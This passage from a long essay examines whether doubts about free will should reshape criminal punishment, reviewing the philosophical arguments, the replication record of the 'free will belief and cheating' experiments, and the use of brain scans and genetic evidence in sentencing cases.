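Morse, in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability*, thinks the burden of proof lies with the reformers. They want to abandon a system that has developed over centuries and agrees with common sense, and their reason is a metaphysical claim that nobody can settle. He says that putting the burden on retributivists begs the question, because it assumes that punishment is unjustifiably harsh. This objection is weak, because Caruso has to assume only that prison harms people, which few retributivists would deny.

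Morse is more persuasive when he says that we do not know whether the replacement would be better. If the state locks up the robber to deter others or to protect the public, he loses the same liberty. Those reasons also rest on moral theories that philosophers dispute, and often on uncertain forecasts of what he will do. Hardly any theory could justify prison if it first had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Courts apply that standard to the facts of a case, not to the moral theory behind the law.

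Caruso can reply that almost everyone accepts a right to defend ourselves and others. That is true of stopping an attacker, but people disagree much more about confining someone for years because of what he might do.

A narrower version of the argument survives this objection. Suppose two sentences would protect the public equally well, and the court prefers the longer one only because the robber deserves it. Doubt about desert is a good reason to choose the shorter one, and a cautious compatibilist could accept this. But this argument counts only against using desert to justify a longer sentence. Caruso himself sets aside weaker retributivists, who say that desert is necessary for punishment but not sufficient. Caution gives us much less reason to reject their view, because requiring desert protects people from punishment.

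### What is left without desert

Greene and Cohen would replace retribution with punishment that does more good than harm. They would keep many of the law's current excuses, since there is little point in threatening young children or people who are insane. A familiar objection is that a purely forward-looking system might execute people for parking offences or frame the innocent. Greene and Cohen reply that such practices would spread too much fear to make society happier.

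This works for parking offences but is much less reassuring about the robber, because a ten-year sentence for robbery would not terrify the public, and voters might welcome it. Morse says that deterrence and incapacitation have been the official reasons for most of the excessive punishments that he and Caruso both condemn, and that retributivists had the better grounds for objecting to them. Greene and Cohen blame retribution's popular appeal for keeping a counterproductive penal system in place. Both claims could be right, since politicians can appeal to both desert and public safety. In that case, removing desert as a justification would not by itself make sentences shorter.

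Denying desert would also remove the objection that a sentence is longer than the offender deserves, so any limit would need another basis. The denial does not provide one, since it is compatible with Greene and Cohen's consequentialism, with the restorative justice that List prefers, and with Caruso and Pereboom's proposal to restrain dangerous people under a right of self-defence. Morse goes further and says that a purely mechanical view of people "entails no positive agenda", because if reasons never influence what we do, we have no reason to adopt any policy. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks conscious reasons have no effect on behaviour, but not to sceptics like Caruso, who think people can respond to reasons and deny only that this makes them deserve suffering.

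Blumoff (2005), in *On the Potential of Neuroscience*, shares Greene and Cohen's hope for a more compassionate law but calls their determinism "wrong, unnecessary, and even dangerous". He fears it would lead the law to stop making its own moral decisions.

Greene and Cohen hope that the law will one day treat all convicted criminals as it now treats people whose behaviour plainly comes from forces beyond their control, "That is, humanely." But the law also gives such people less protection from being locked up. According to Morse, the state in English-speaking countries may confine someone who has committed a crime, or someone who is dangerous and not responsible for it, for instance because of a mental disorder. It must leave a dangerous person who is responsible alone until he offends, however likely that is. This rule protects the robber's younger brother, who has the same addiction but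 has never robbed anyone, because the law regards him as responsible. If nobody is responsible, he loses that protection, and the sceptic has to find another reason to leave him alone.

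## What people do when told that free will is an illusion

Greene and Cohen hoped that neuroscience would make people less vengeful, but other writers fear that it will make them less honest. *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will* (Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2014) describes the concern that widespread scepticism about free will could undermine morality. Since 2008, psychologists have tested both ideas by giving people a text that denies free will and seeing whether they cheat more or punish less than people who read something else.

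### The cheating experiments

Vohs and Schooler started this research with the experiments in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). They gave each of 30 undergraduates one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a 1994 book by the Nobel prizewinner Francis Crick. One group read that rational people, including most scientists, now recognise free will as an illusion. The other group read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will.

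The students then did 20 sums in their heads, each a string of ten numbers to add and subtract. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. They also said that nobody would know whether a student had pressed it, though the computer kept count. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear on 14.0 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 9.7 for the others. They also reported weaker belief in free will on a questionnaire.

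In the first experiment, a student who did nothing counted as a cheat, so the passage might have made people listless rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler recognised this and designed a second experiment in which cheating took some effort. They recruited 122 undergraduates. Some spent a minute on each of 15 deterministic statements, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Others read statements in favour of free will, or neutral facts about things like sugar cane. All of them then worked on 15 problems from practice papers for an American graduate admissions test, at $1 for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and left, telling the students to mark their own papers, shred them and take their pay from an envelope. In two further groups, the experimenter marked the papers. The students who had read the deterministic statements and paid themselves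 took more money than those in any other group.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Because of the shredder, the researchers knew only how much each group of two to five students had taken, so they credited every member with the group's average. The published analysis counts all 119 usable students separately and finds a clear difference between the five conditions (*p* < 0.01). A corrected version of Vohs and Schooler's paper on Vohs's university website uses 72 data points, about the number left if each self-paying group counts once. In that version, the overall difference is no longer significant (*p* = 0.068), although students in the deterministic condition still took more on average than those in the other four combined (*p* = 0.01). In the space-bar experiment, the averages and spreads imply a *p*-value of about 0.02 if the two groups were equal in size, not the reported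 *p* < 0.01.

The effects were also surprisingly large for a few pages of reading. One short passage from Crick lowered belief in free will by 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another) and raised cheating by 0.88.

Vohs and Schooler nevertheless wrote that if deterministic messages make people behave worse, finding ways of "insulating the public against this danger" becomes imperative. They noted that the share of students admitting to using a cheat sheet in an exam had risen from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, while belief in personal control had fallen. Many other things also changed over those twenty years. Vohs and Schooler also warned against reading too much into experiments on minor dishonesty, and suggested that a deterministic outlook might make people more compassionate and less keen on retribution.

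### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2015 a team repeated the Crick experiment as part of a large project to check findings in psychology, and found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5*, published in 2020, tested whether this was because the arguments against free will had been too hard to follow and the questionnaire too unreliable. Even with an easier text and a better questionnaire, neither belief in free will nor cheating changed.

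*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies, all run online with American participants. The first had 162 people read the deterministic statements for 30 seconds each, and the next two used Crick's text with 283 and 268 people. Belief in free will did not fall in any of these three studies. Participants in the second and third studies also solved 15 problems on paper and reported their own scores, knowing that nobody could check. Those who had read Crick's argument against free will claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the others, 9.5 compared with 10.3 in one study and 9.8 compared with 10.1 in the other.

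The team then returned to the statements, gave people the full minute for each, and recruited 804 participants. This time belief in free will did fall, but by only 0.13 standard deviations on the main questionnaire. The last study, with 982 people, combined the statements with the self-marked test. Belief fell by 0.15 standard deviations, and the two groups claimed almost the same scores, 9.9 for those who had read the statements and 10.1 for those who had not.

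These studies are much larger than the originals and the researchers registered four of them in advance, so they deserve more weight. But nobody marked the answers in their test of cheating, so the scores people claimed can't be compared with their real ones. The reward was also smaller. The ten people with the highest scores received $10 each, whereas Vohs and Schooler's students could take a dollar for every answer they claimed to have got right. If hardly anyone cheated, the statements had little cheating to increase.

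### What 145 experiments show

By 2019 psychologists had done enough experiments to pool their results. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Jonathan Schooler, one of the people who raised the alarm, is a coauthor. The table gives the main results. The effect size, *g*, is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average for people who read texts against free will and the average for the comparison group.

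| Question | Experiments | *g* | 95% interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does belief in free will fall? | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Does antisocial behaviour increase? | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Does cheating increase? | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Does punishment decrease? | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The last column corrects for publication bias, using Genschow and colleagues' estimates of what an experiment with no sampling error would have found. A small experiment can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the effects in the small studies they publish will be exaggerated. Genschow and colleagues found this pattern in all three kinds of behaviour in the table, where small experiments found effects and large ones mostly did not.

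Belief in free will does fall, but not by much. An effect of −0.29 means that the average person who read a text against free will believed in it less than about 61% of the comparison group did, instead of the 50% expected if the text had no effect. Even this difference is partly due to what the comparison group read. The effect was only −0.18 when that group read something neutral, and −0.42 when it read something in favour of free will. The change also seems to fade within the session, from −0.38 when researchers measured it straight away to −0.21 when participants did another task first.

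The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. The pooled effect on antisocial behaviour, which includes cheating, aggression and prejudice, is respectable before the correction but disappears after it. The cheating result depends heavily on Vohs and Schooler's 2008 paper, which supplied three of the four measurements behind the very large effect (0.94) found in experiments that demonstrably lowered belief in free will. Experiments that had not shown a fall in belief had an average effect of 0.02.

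A small effect on behaviour could exist despite the zeros. Genschow and colleagues entered zero wherever the correction overshot and reversed the direction of an effect, and they warn that the correction is unreliable with as few as eight or nine experiments. A separate analysis of the *p*-values from 49 experiments with significant results, ten of them unpublished, was inconclusive. A small effect would also be hard to find. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculate that researchers would need more than 1,500 people in each group just to have a good chance of detecting a fall in belief of the size they observed.

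### Do people punish less?

For the reform of criminal law, the effect on punishment matters more than the effect on cheating. The best-known result comes from *Free Will and Punishment* (2014), by Azim Shariff and colleagues. In one experiment, some participants read Crick's attack on free will and others read a neutral passage. Everyone then read about a man who had beaten another man to death and would receive treatment that almost always prevented reoffending. Any prison term the participants added would therefore serve little purpose except retribution, though it might still deter other people. Those who had read Crick recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten.

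Shariff and colleagues also found that people with weaker belief in free will held less retributive attitudes, and that students became less retributive after a course in neuroscience. They suggested that such messages could move judges and jurors towards being "less punitive and less retributive in general". Greene and Cohen predicted this effect. Halving a homicide sentence would be a big change.

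Later research has not borne it out. Andrew Monroe and colleagues found no effect on blame or punishment in 2017, and the pooled effect in Genschow and colleagues' analysis was small even before correction. The 2014 result could be a false positive, or there could be a real but much smaller effect. Genschow was also one of the researchers who gave texts against free will to professional judges. The judges came to believe in free will less, but their judgments did not change. That is only one study, though it tested the people whose decisions Greene and Cohen most wanted to influence. (A well-known experiment on American judges and psychopathy asked something else, namely whether a biological explanation of one defendant's behaviour changes his sentence.)

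Surveys find that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour harsher retributive punishment, and several studies have replicated this. But the desire to punish may produce the belief in free will. In *Neuroscience, Free Will and Retribution*, Shaw and Blakey describe an experiment in which some participants read about an unemployed father of two who collected discarded cans and sold them for recycling, and others read about a man in the same circumstances who committed a burglary. Participants attributed more free will to the burglar than to the can collector. Those who had read about the burglar were also more likely to say that free will exists in general.

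If people believe in free will partly because they want to blame somebody, arguing against free will is a poor way to make them less punitive. They will believe in it again as soon as they read about another murder and get angry.

### Blaming the brain

In all these experiments, participants were told outright that free will does not exist. Most people are more likely to encounter neuroscience as an explanation of a particular trait. *No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy* (Blakey, Askelund et al., 2018) tested whether such an explanation affects behaviour. The study was prompted by the concern that as courts and prisons use more brain science, offenders will learn about the supposed neural causes of their own conduct, and some might conclude that they cannot help it.

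The researchers recruited 760 people from 47 countries, mostly through social media and university mailing lists. Participants read about a "moral alarm", a system that makes people anxious when they behave badly and that psychopaths lack. Half read that the alarm was in the brain and worked through electrical signals and chemical reactions, and the other half read that it was in the mind and worked through thoughts and emotions. The two texts were otherwise almost identical. The researchers then falsely told participants that their own alarm was about 20% stronger or weaker than average, supposedly based on their Facebook likes.

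Blakey and colleagues expected people with a "weak" alarm to cheat more in a dice game and to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, especially if they had read about their brains. They found no evidence that the neural explanation changed moral behaviour.

The result eases one specific fear, that people will excuse themselves once they think of their faults as features of their brains. But swapping a few words is a weak intervention, and participants may not have taken an assessment based on their Facebook likes seriously. An offender who hears a psychiatrist explain his brain scan in court has more reason to believe the explanation, and more to gain from believing it.

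### Why the experiments say little about policy

Greene and Cohen were describing people who grow up with brain scanners in their classrooms, whereas the participants in these experiments read for perhaps fifteen minutes and answered questions shortly afterwards. Such short experiments cannot establish how a lifetime of these messages would affect people. The effect might be much larger, or it might be smaller, because people who have had years to think about determinism may find, as compatibilists do, that they can go on much as before.

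The participants were mostly students or people who take online surveys for money. Some of the online participants were too familiar with the subject. In one set of studies, 30% of them said they had already taken part in research on free will. Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded such people, but not every team has done so. The change in belief is also so small that finding no effect on behaviour does not show that a larger change would have none.

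It is also unclear what the participants thought they were giving up. One of Vohs and Schooler's statements in favour of free will was "Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will", which treats free will as self-control. Pereboom and Caruso do not deny that people can resist temptation, so participants who took the attack on free will as an attack on self-control would be giving up a belief that sceptics still hold. Genschow and colleagues found that the texts also made people more fatalistic and weakened their belief in dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the body. Changes in these other beliefs may explain the effects on behaviour. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* reports evidence for this from a replication of an earlier experiment on helping.

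Questions about responsibility have the same problem. When people say that an offender in a deterministic world is "morally responsible", they might mean that he deserves to suffer, or only that his act should be condemned or that he should be kept off the streets. Shaw and Blakey asked 602 people about an offender whose biology, upbringing and circumstances had made his decision inevitable. Most said that he was not morally responsible, and more said so when the researchers made it clear that they could deny his responsibility and still condemn the crime or support measures to protect the public. Some of the apparent public support for making offenders suffer because they deserve it may therefore be support for condemning crime or protecting the public. This is more encouraging for reformers than the results of the experiments with Crick's text.

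### What scientists should say in public

The philosopher Saul Smilansky agrees with sceptics that nobody has libertarian free will, but thinks we are lucky that most people believe they have it. He calls this view illusionism and sets it out in his 2000 book *Free Will and Illusion*. He wants those who see through the illusion to be careful about disturbing it, but does not want anyone to spread it, because people already have it.

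One of Smilansky's reasons is that scepticism gives people an excuse in advance. A man tempted to rob a shop could tell himself that he won't truly deserve blame, whatever he does. Smilansky also fears that people's strong feeling that we must not punish the innocent would weaken if they came to think that the guilty don't deserve punishment either. He thinks, too, that people would find it harder to take pride in their achievements or to feel proper remorse.

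The cheating experiments come closest to testing Smilansky's point about excuses, and they give it little support. His point about the innocent is stronger, and nobody has tested it in this way. It concerns what a whole society, after decades of scepticism, would tolerate being done to people like the robber's younger brother, who is dangerous but has done nothing. Illusionism also harms offenders, because if Smilansky is right about free will, courts are sending them to prison for longer based on a belief that he knows to be false.

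Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thought public denials of free will were mistaken, and he called the sweeping ones close to socially irresponsible. He told a story about a neurosurgeon who implants a device in a patient's brain to treat his compulsions and then tells him, as a joke, that her team will control everything he does. The patient believes her, stops restraining himself, behaves badly and ends up in court. Dennett thought the surgeon had done something terrible, and that neuroscientists who tell the public that nobody has free will are doing the same to millions of people.

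The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon's patient thinks that somebody else is steering him, while a sceptic tells people only that their own decisions have causes. Whether the public would notice this difference is an empirical question, and the evidence that people respond like the patient comes largely from the experiments whose results later researchers could not reproduce.

The biologist Jerry Coyne, a determinist, rejects this kind of argument in *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (2013), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He says creationists use the same argument against evolution. His point is a good one against anybody who treats bad consequences as evidence that people have free will, but not against Dennett, who had other reasons for believing in free will, or Smilansky, who agrees that the belief is false.

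Sceptics also reply that belief in free will does harm, because it encourages people to be cruel to those who fail or offend. Why Evolution Is True's *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences of giving up* (2022) lists more empathy and less appetite for retribution among the benefits of giving up the belief. Surveys offer the sceptics some support, since people who believe strongly in free will are also more inclined to think that the world is just and that people get what they deserve. Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, let participants give each other painful electric shocks. Women who had read a text against free will gave fewer shocks and were less vindictive, but the effect did not appear among men.

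But sceptics who hope that doubting free will makes people less punitive rely on the same kind of evidence as critics who fear that it makes people cheat. If reading a brief text against free will does not make people cheat, it does not reliably make them less punitive either. Biological explanations of mental illness can even make people warier of those who have it. Neither side has shown that public opinion about free will changes how people treat one another.

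This evidence gives no reason to keep quiet about scepticism about free will. In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People*, Crone and Levy (2018) found no sign in four studies that people who believe in free will behave better. They want more research before anyone discourages scepticism on moral grounds. Nadelhoffer and colleagues think worries about public morals are "likely to be misplaced".

Scientists still have a duty to be accurate. A neuroscientist who tells a journalist that we only feel as if we choose goes far beyond what recordings of people flicking their wrists can show, and would be misleading the public even if nobody behaved worse as a result. Genschow and colleagues ask those who discuss free will in public to separate scientific facts from philosophical speculation. Sceptics could still argue their case, provided they presented it as a philosophical argument and did not claim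 that brain scans had settled it.

Shaw and Blakey also ask anyone who wants to change public attitudes to punishment to explain in detail what their view means for sentencing. People who say they reject retribution often still give weight to an offender's blameworthiness when they choose a sentence, and Shaw and Blakey's own results suggest that reading about determinism may not change this. They also expect arguments against retribution to persuade more people when reformers describe other ways of condemning crime and protecting the public. Someone who hears that the robber does not deserve his three years will want to know whether he should serve one year, three or ten, and will have to decide alone if the scientist has no answer.

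## Brain evidence in criminal courts

A robber's lawyer could use neuroscience to argue that brain activity determines what everybody does, so nobody deserves punishment. This would do little for her client, because it applies equally to every other robber and so gives the judge no reason to treat him differently. She would do better to produce a scan showing that a car accident had damaged his frontal lobes, and to argue that he is worse than most people at resisting impulses. That argument relies on a contrast with people who can control themselves, so it assumes that most people are responsible for what they do.

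Lawyers who use brain evidence usually compare the defendant with other people. The legal scholar Nita Farahany and a team of students found more than 1,500 opinions from 2005 to 2012 in which an American appellate judge mentioned neurological or genetic evidence used in a criminal defence. According to Scientific American's *My Brain Made Me Pull the Trigger*, Farahany described the most common claim as "Please decrease my punishment because I was more impulsive than the next person".

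The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which American judges can consult, lists uses of brain evidence that include showing how badly someone was injured, supporting a defence of insanity or reduced capacity, and assessing competence. None of these depends on whether people in general have free will. Morse (2014), in *The Status of NeuroLaw*, says that people who mention free will in court are usually only stating a conclusion, reached on other grounds, about whether the defendant was responsible. Courts ask narrower questions, such as whether the defendant intended the act.

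Suppose a man with schizophrenia shoots his neighbour. As Rigoni and colleagues point out, he has committed no crime if the gun went off by accident, because he had no guilty mind. If he fired on purpose during a psychotic episode, a court may find him insane. Libet's experiments on the urge to flick a wrist do not help a court tell these cases apart.

### How often brain evidence succeeds

The largest count of criminal cases involving neuroscientific evidence comes from the United States. In *How Experts Have Dominated the Neuroscience Narrative in Criminal Cases* (2022), the legal scholar Deborah Denno found 8,358 such cases between 1900 and 2020. Her broad definition of such evidence includes psychological tests and medical experts' testimony as well as brain scans. Nearly two-thirds of the cases began as capital cases.

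Insanity was an issue in 3,300 of the cases. Experts testified in 97% of these, but lawyers introduced scans in only 6%, rising to 12.5% in the last three decades. Between 1990 and 2020, courts ruled for the defendant on some point about insanity in 86 of 550 cases (16%), sometimes because of an error at the trial. They found the defendant insane in 23 (4%). These defendants typically had a severe, well-documented illness that caused delusions. Scans featured in only two of the 23 cases.

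*The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* cites an estimate that about 20% of defendants who use neuroscience in their defence get a favourable outcome. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have got one without it. The cases Denno studied come from published opinions, which leave out plea bargains.

In a newer analysis, published in 2026, Denno looked at 7,776 defendants over the same 120 years and found information about a brain injury in 7.7% of cases. The share rose from 4–5% before 1980 to 14% in 2020. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence in Brain Injury Cases* summarises the analysis.

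The most detailed count of neuroscientific evidence in sentencing is Australian. *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* (Alimardani, 2023) examined decisions about 340 offenders in New South Wales, in cases that began before the end of 2016. It recorded whether the judge treated the evidence as a reason for a lighter or a heavier sentence.

| How the evidence counted | All 340 offenders | The 64 with a brain scan |
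|---|---|---|
| Only towards a lighter sentence | 128 (38%) | 23 (36%) |
| In both directions | 18 (5%) | 3 (5%) |
| Only towards a heavier sentence | 1 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Not at all, or unclear | 193 (57%) | 38 (59%) |

The scans seem to have made little difference, since the two columns are almost the same. In more than half of the cases with a scan, the scan showed no abnormality or the result was unclear. Alimardani also warns that he could not separate the influence of brain evidence from that of other evidence about the offender's mental state, or tell how much the brain evidence shortened a sentence.

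### Less blame, more danger

Legal scholars call brain evidence a double-edged sword because it can support either a shorter or a longer sentence. Damage to a robber's frontal lobes may have made it harder for him to hold back, which is a reason to blame him less and matters if the aim is retribution. But the damage will still be there when he leaves prison, so if the aim is incapacitation, it is a reason to keep him inside for longer.

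The High Court of Australia twice considered how to sentence a brain-damaged man called Veen. In 1979 it replaced his life sentence for manslaughter with one of twelve years. After his release he killed again and received another life sentence. In 1988 the court accepted that his condition made him less culpable and more dangerous. It ruled that judges may not exceed a proportionate sentence to protect the public, or punish an offender more heavily than if he had no mental abnormality. Desert can provide this kind of limit. But most of the judges also thought life was proportionate to his second killing, so the limit did not shorten his sentence.

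Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, tested how American judges deal with the conflict. They asked 181 state trial judges to sentence an imaginary man for aggravated battery, in a case adapted from a real murder. All the judges read a psychiatrist's testimony that the man was a psychopath, and were told that treatment does not work on adult psychopaths. Some also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which affects how the body breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers in the brain. The researchers also varied whether the defence or the prosecution presented the testimony.

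The judges who read only the diagnosis gave him 13.9 years on average, and those who also read the biological explanation gave him 12.8. The explanation made them treat his psychopathy as less of an aggravating factor. But Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* reports that they tended to see him as dangerous either way, and that real courts give non-psychopaths an average of nine years for this offence. Even with the explanation, he got almost four years more. One judge quoted by the British Psychological Society said that "these factors balance out".

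Robert Sapolsky called the research a "heartening advance" in the Los Angeles Times' *Brain science's day in court* (2012). The judges did not share his reasoning, however. They still blamed the man and took about 8% off his sentence. The reason for the reduction is also unclear. Both groups of judges read about a man with the same diagnosis who had committed the same crime, and the biological explanation given to one group added only a cause. Unless it convinced some judges that the diagnosis was sounder, they were making what Morse calls the psycholegal error. An expert consulted by the Science Media Centre noted that addiction and antisocial personality disorder also have biological bases, and that half of all prisoners are diagnosed with the latter. If a biological cause is enough to shorten a psychopath's sentence, it should also shorten the sentences of people with those conditions.

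In *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues (2019) report the other main criticisms of the experiment. The judges were told that treatment does not work, which pushed them towards thinking about danger and retribution. The experiment had no comparison group without the diagnosis, and psychopathy is not a diagnosis in the standard American psychiatric manual.

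Researchers who repeated the experiment with German judges got a different result. The genetic explanation made the judges rate the man as less responsible but did not change his average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the explanation, 23% of judges ordered involuntary commitment to a forensic psychiatric hospital, compared with 6% without it. German law allows such orders for dangerous offenders whose responsibility was absent or reduced, and the orders have no fixed end date. Evidence that lowers blame can therefore help put someone in hospital indefinitely. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues ran a version with 317 German law students and found no difference in prison terms or type of custody, so the effect may not be reliable.

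American lay people responded in a similar way in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*. Evidence of a brain-based impulse disorder led them to choose shorter prison terms and longer involuntary hospital stays. Three other experiments with mock jurors, listed in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, had 825, 208 and 237 participants and found no overall change in verdicts or sentences. In the one with 208, though, the evidence made a death sentence less likely for defendants who seemed at high risk of being dangerous in future.

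In real courts, brain evidence rarely seems to count against defendants. Courts in New South Wales treated it as a reason for a heavier sentence in 19 of 340 cases, and in 18 of those they also treated it as a reason for a lighter one. In a 2026 analysis, Denno found that American prosecutors raised future danger in only 26 brain injury cases, about 4%, and in about a third of those they linked the danger to a different condition. She concludes that the risk is too low to justify withholding evidence of a brain injury.

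This is probably good advice on average, but the counts include only evidence that someone chose to present. In one New South Wales murder case, the defence did not present a psychiatrist's report that the client, Sumpton, probably had brain damage from alcohol. The report also warned that he might reoffend if he kept drinking, and the appeal court thought this was a main reason his lawyers had not used it. If many lawyers do the same, brain evidence will look safer in the records than it is.

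### The Bayout case

In 2007 Abdelmalek Bayout, an Algerian living in Italy, stabbed a man to death in Udine. He said the man had insulted him over the eye make-up he wore for religious reasons. *Nature* reported in 2009 that genetic evidence had shortened his sentence.

Italian judges can reduce a sentence if mental illness greatly diminished the offender's capacity to understand or control what he was doing. The trial judge accepted that Bayout was mentally ill and gave him nine years and two months, about three years less than he would otherwise have received. On appeal, a judge in Trieste asked for a new report. The experts, Pietro Pietrini and Giuseppe Sartori (who also co-wrote *Looking for the right intention*), reported abnormalities in Bayout's brain scans and variants of five genes that earlier research had linked to violence, including low-activity MAOA. The judge found the MAOA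 result especially persuasive. He thought Bayout's genes made him more likely to become aggressive under stress, and reduced the sentence by another year.

*Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* explains that experts usually assess insanity in unstructured interviews, which rely heavily on what defendants say about themselves. This makes a laboratory test attractive.

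But the court could learn little about Bayout from the test. In the best-known study of the gene, summarised by Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues, the low-activity version significantly raised the risk of antisocial behaviour only among males who had been maltreated as children. A later analysis that pooled many studies found no consistent link between aggression and any of the gene variants it covered. About a third of men of European descent carry the low-activity version, and very few of them kill anyone. The geneticist Steve Jones told *Nature* that men commit about 90% of murders, and asked whether all men should therefore get shorter sentences.

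The trial judge had already reduced the sentence because Bayout was ill. The appeal judge took off a further year, mainly because Bayout's genes might have contributed to his aggression, much as the judges in Aspinwall's experiment did. He thought Bayout's genes set him apart from other people, and did not suggest that nobody is responsible for what they do. In 2011 a judge in Como reasoned similarly about Stefania Albertani, who had killed her sister. She received twenty years instead of life, partly because scans and genetic tests supported a finding of partial insanity.

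### From group averages to one defendant

Most research on the brain and crime compares groups. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* (Mobbs, Lau and colleagues, 2007) cites a study that found people with antisocial personality disorder had 11% less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. A defence lawyer might be tempted to show that her client has a similarly low amount of grey matter there.

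A real difference between the group averages may still be weak evidence about one defendant. Suppose, for illustration, that grey matter has a standard deviation of 11% within each group and that 3% of men have the disorder. About 16% of men without the disorder would then have no more grey matter than the average man with it. Out of 10,000 men, that makes about 1,550 without the disorder and 150 with it, so a man with that little grey matter would have only about one chance in eleven of having the disorder. The probability would be higher for a defendant, because the disorder is more common among defendants, but the diagnosis would still not show that he was unable to control himself at the time of the crime.

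Bigenwald and Chambon point out that experts scan defendants after the crime, sometimes long after, and usually cannot tell whether an abnormality was there at the time. Even a large abnormality does not prove a disability, since some people live without unusual difficulties after surgeons have removed half of their brain. Scans of brain activity are even harder to interpret for an individual, because the same region takes part in many tasks and the signal is noisy.

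These problems arise even when the defense claims serious mental illness. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes the case of Philip Chism, who was fourteen when he committed a rape and murder in Massachusetts. His lawyers argued that he was not criminally responsible, and cited a scan showing differences in the size of certain brain structures that were consistent with schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia often have such differences, but other people can have them too. The jury convicted him, and the state's highest court upheld the convictions in 2025.

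Evidence that compares a defendant with his own earlier self avoids much of this difficulty. In 2007 a New South Wales court sentenced Lea-Caton, who had guarded two kidnap victims while his accomplices killed them. Years earlier, a car accident had fractured the front of his skull. His sister said that it had changed his personality and that he could no longer make decisions under pressure. The judgment mentions no convictions from before the accident and several from after it. An MRI scan supported a diagnosis of frontal lobe damage, and psychological tests fitted his sister's account. The judge found that the injury had "somewhat" reduced his ability to get out of the situation, and gave him 22 years. Research on groups still helped by showing that such an injury can cause these changes, and his history showed that it probably had.

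### Juveniles and young adults

Group averages are better evidence for a rule about a whole group than for a judgment about one defendant. The US Supreme Court made such a rule in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which barred the death penalty for juveniles. The court reasoned that juveniles are less blameworthy than adults because they are less mature, more open to pressure from others and less settled in character. It acknowledged that some seventeen-year-olds are more mature than some adults. But it thought that even experts struggle to identify the rare juvenile who is beyond reform, so it preferred a rule for all juveniles to case-by-case judgments.

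Brain science had little visible influence on this decision. The majority relied on behavioural and social research and on what "any parent knows". Justice Scalia noted in dissent that the American Psychological Association had once told the court, in an abortion case, that young people of fourteen or fifteen reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do. Psychologists have since answered, mostly from studies of behaviour, that adolescents can reason well when calm and still act rashly when excited or among friends.

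Brain evidence became more prominent in the next two rulings. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) ended life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and the majority mentioned that the parts of the brain involved in controlling behaviour continue to mature through late adolescence. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) ended automatic life without parole for juveniles who had killed. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the scientific evidence had become stronger since the earlier cases. In both decisions the brain findings supported a conclusion the court had already reached without them, so Morse has a good case that the behavioural evidence would have been enough. The findings may still have reassured the judges that the differences in behaviour were not just a product of upbringing or fashion.

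The Supreme Court then stopped extending this line of cases. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) it held that a judge need not find that a juvenile murderer is beyond reform before sentencing him to life without parole, as long as the judge is free to choose a lighter sentence. Federal courts have also refused to apply *Miller* to crimes committed at eighteen or older. In 2020 an appeals court overturned a Connecticut judge's ruling that had applied it to a man who was eighteen at the time of his crimes.

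Some state courts have gone further under their own constitutions. Washington's supreme court ended automatic life without parole for people aged eighteen to twenty in 2021. Michigan's did so for eighteen-year-olds in 2022 and for those aged nineteen and twenty in 2025. In 2024 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled out life without parole altogether for anyone under twenty-one at the time of the crime. It relied on expert evidence that eighteen- to twenty-year-olds resemble sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds in how well they control impulses in emotional situations. The experts also said that young people this age take more risks for rewards than older adults, give in more easily to their friends, and have more capacity to change.

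Brain research cannot establish that the line should be at twenty-one, because different regions mature at different rates into the mid-twenties, with no sharp change on any birthday. The robber, at twenty-six, is too old for all these rules, but so is a twenty-two-year-old man with a less mature brain. Legislators and judges have to choose an age for practical and moral reasons.

These rulings also depend on desert. The courts held that the harshest sentences are disproportionate for young offenders partly because the young are less blameworthy than mature adults. Someone who thinks that nobody is ever blameworthy cannot use that reason, and would have to rely on young people's greater capacity to change. That capacity matters in practice under the Massachusetts ruling, which gave people who had killed at eighteen, nineteen or twenty the chance of a parole hearing, where the board considers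 whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend.

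## The proposal to replace punishment with quarantine

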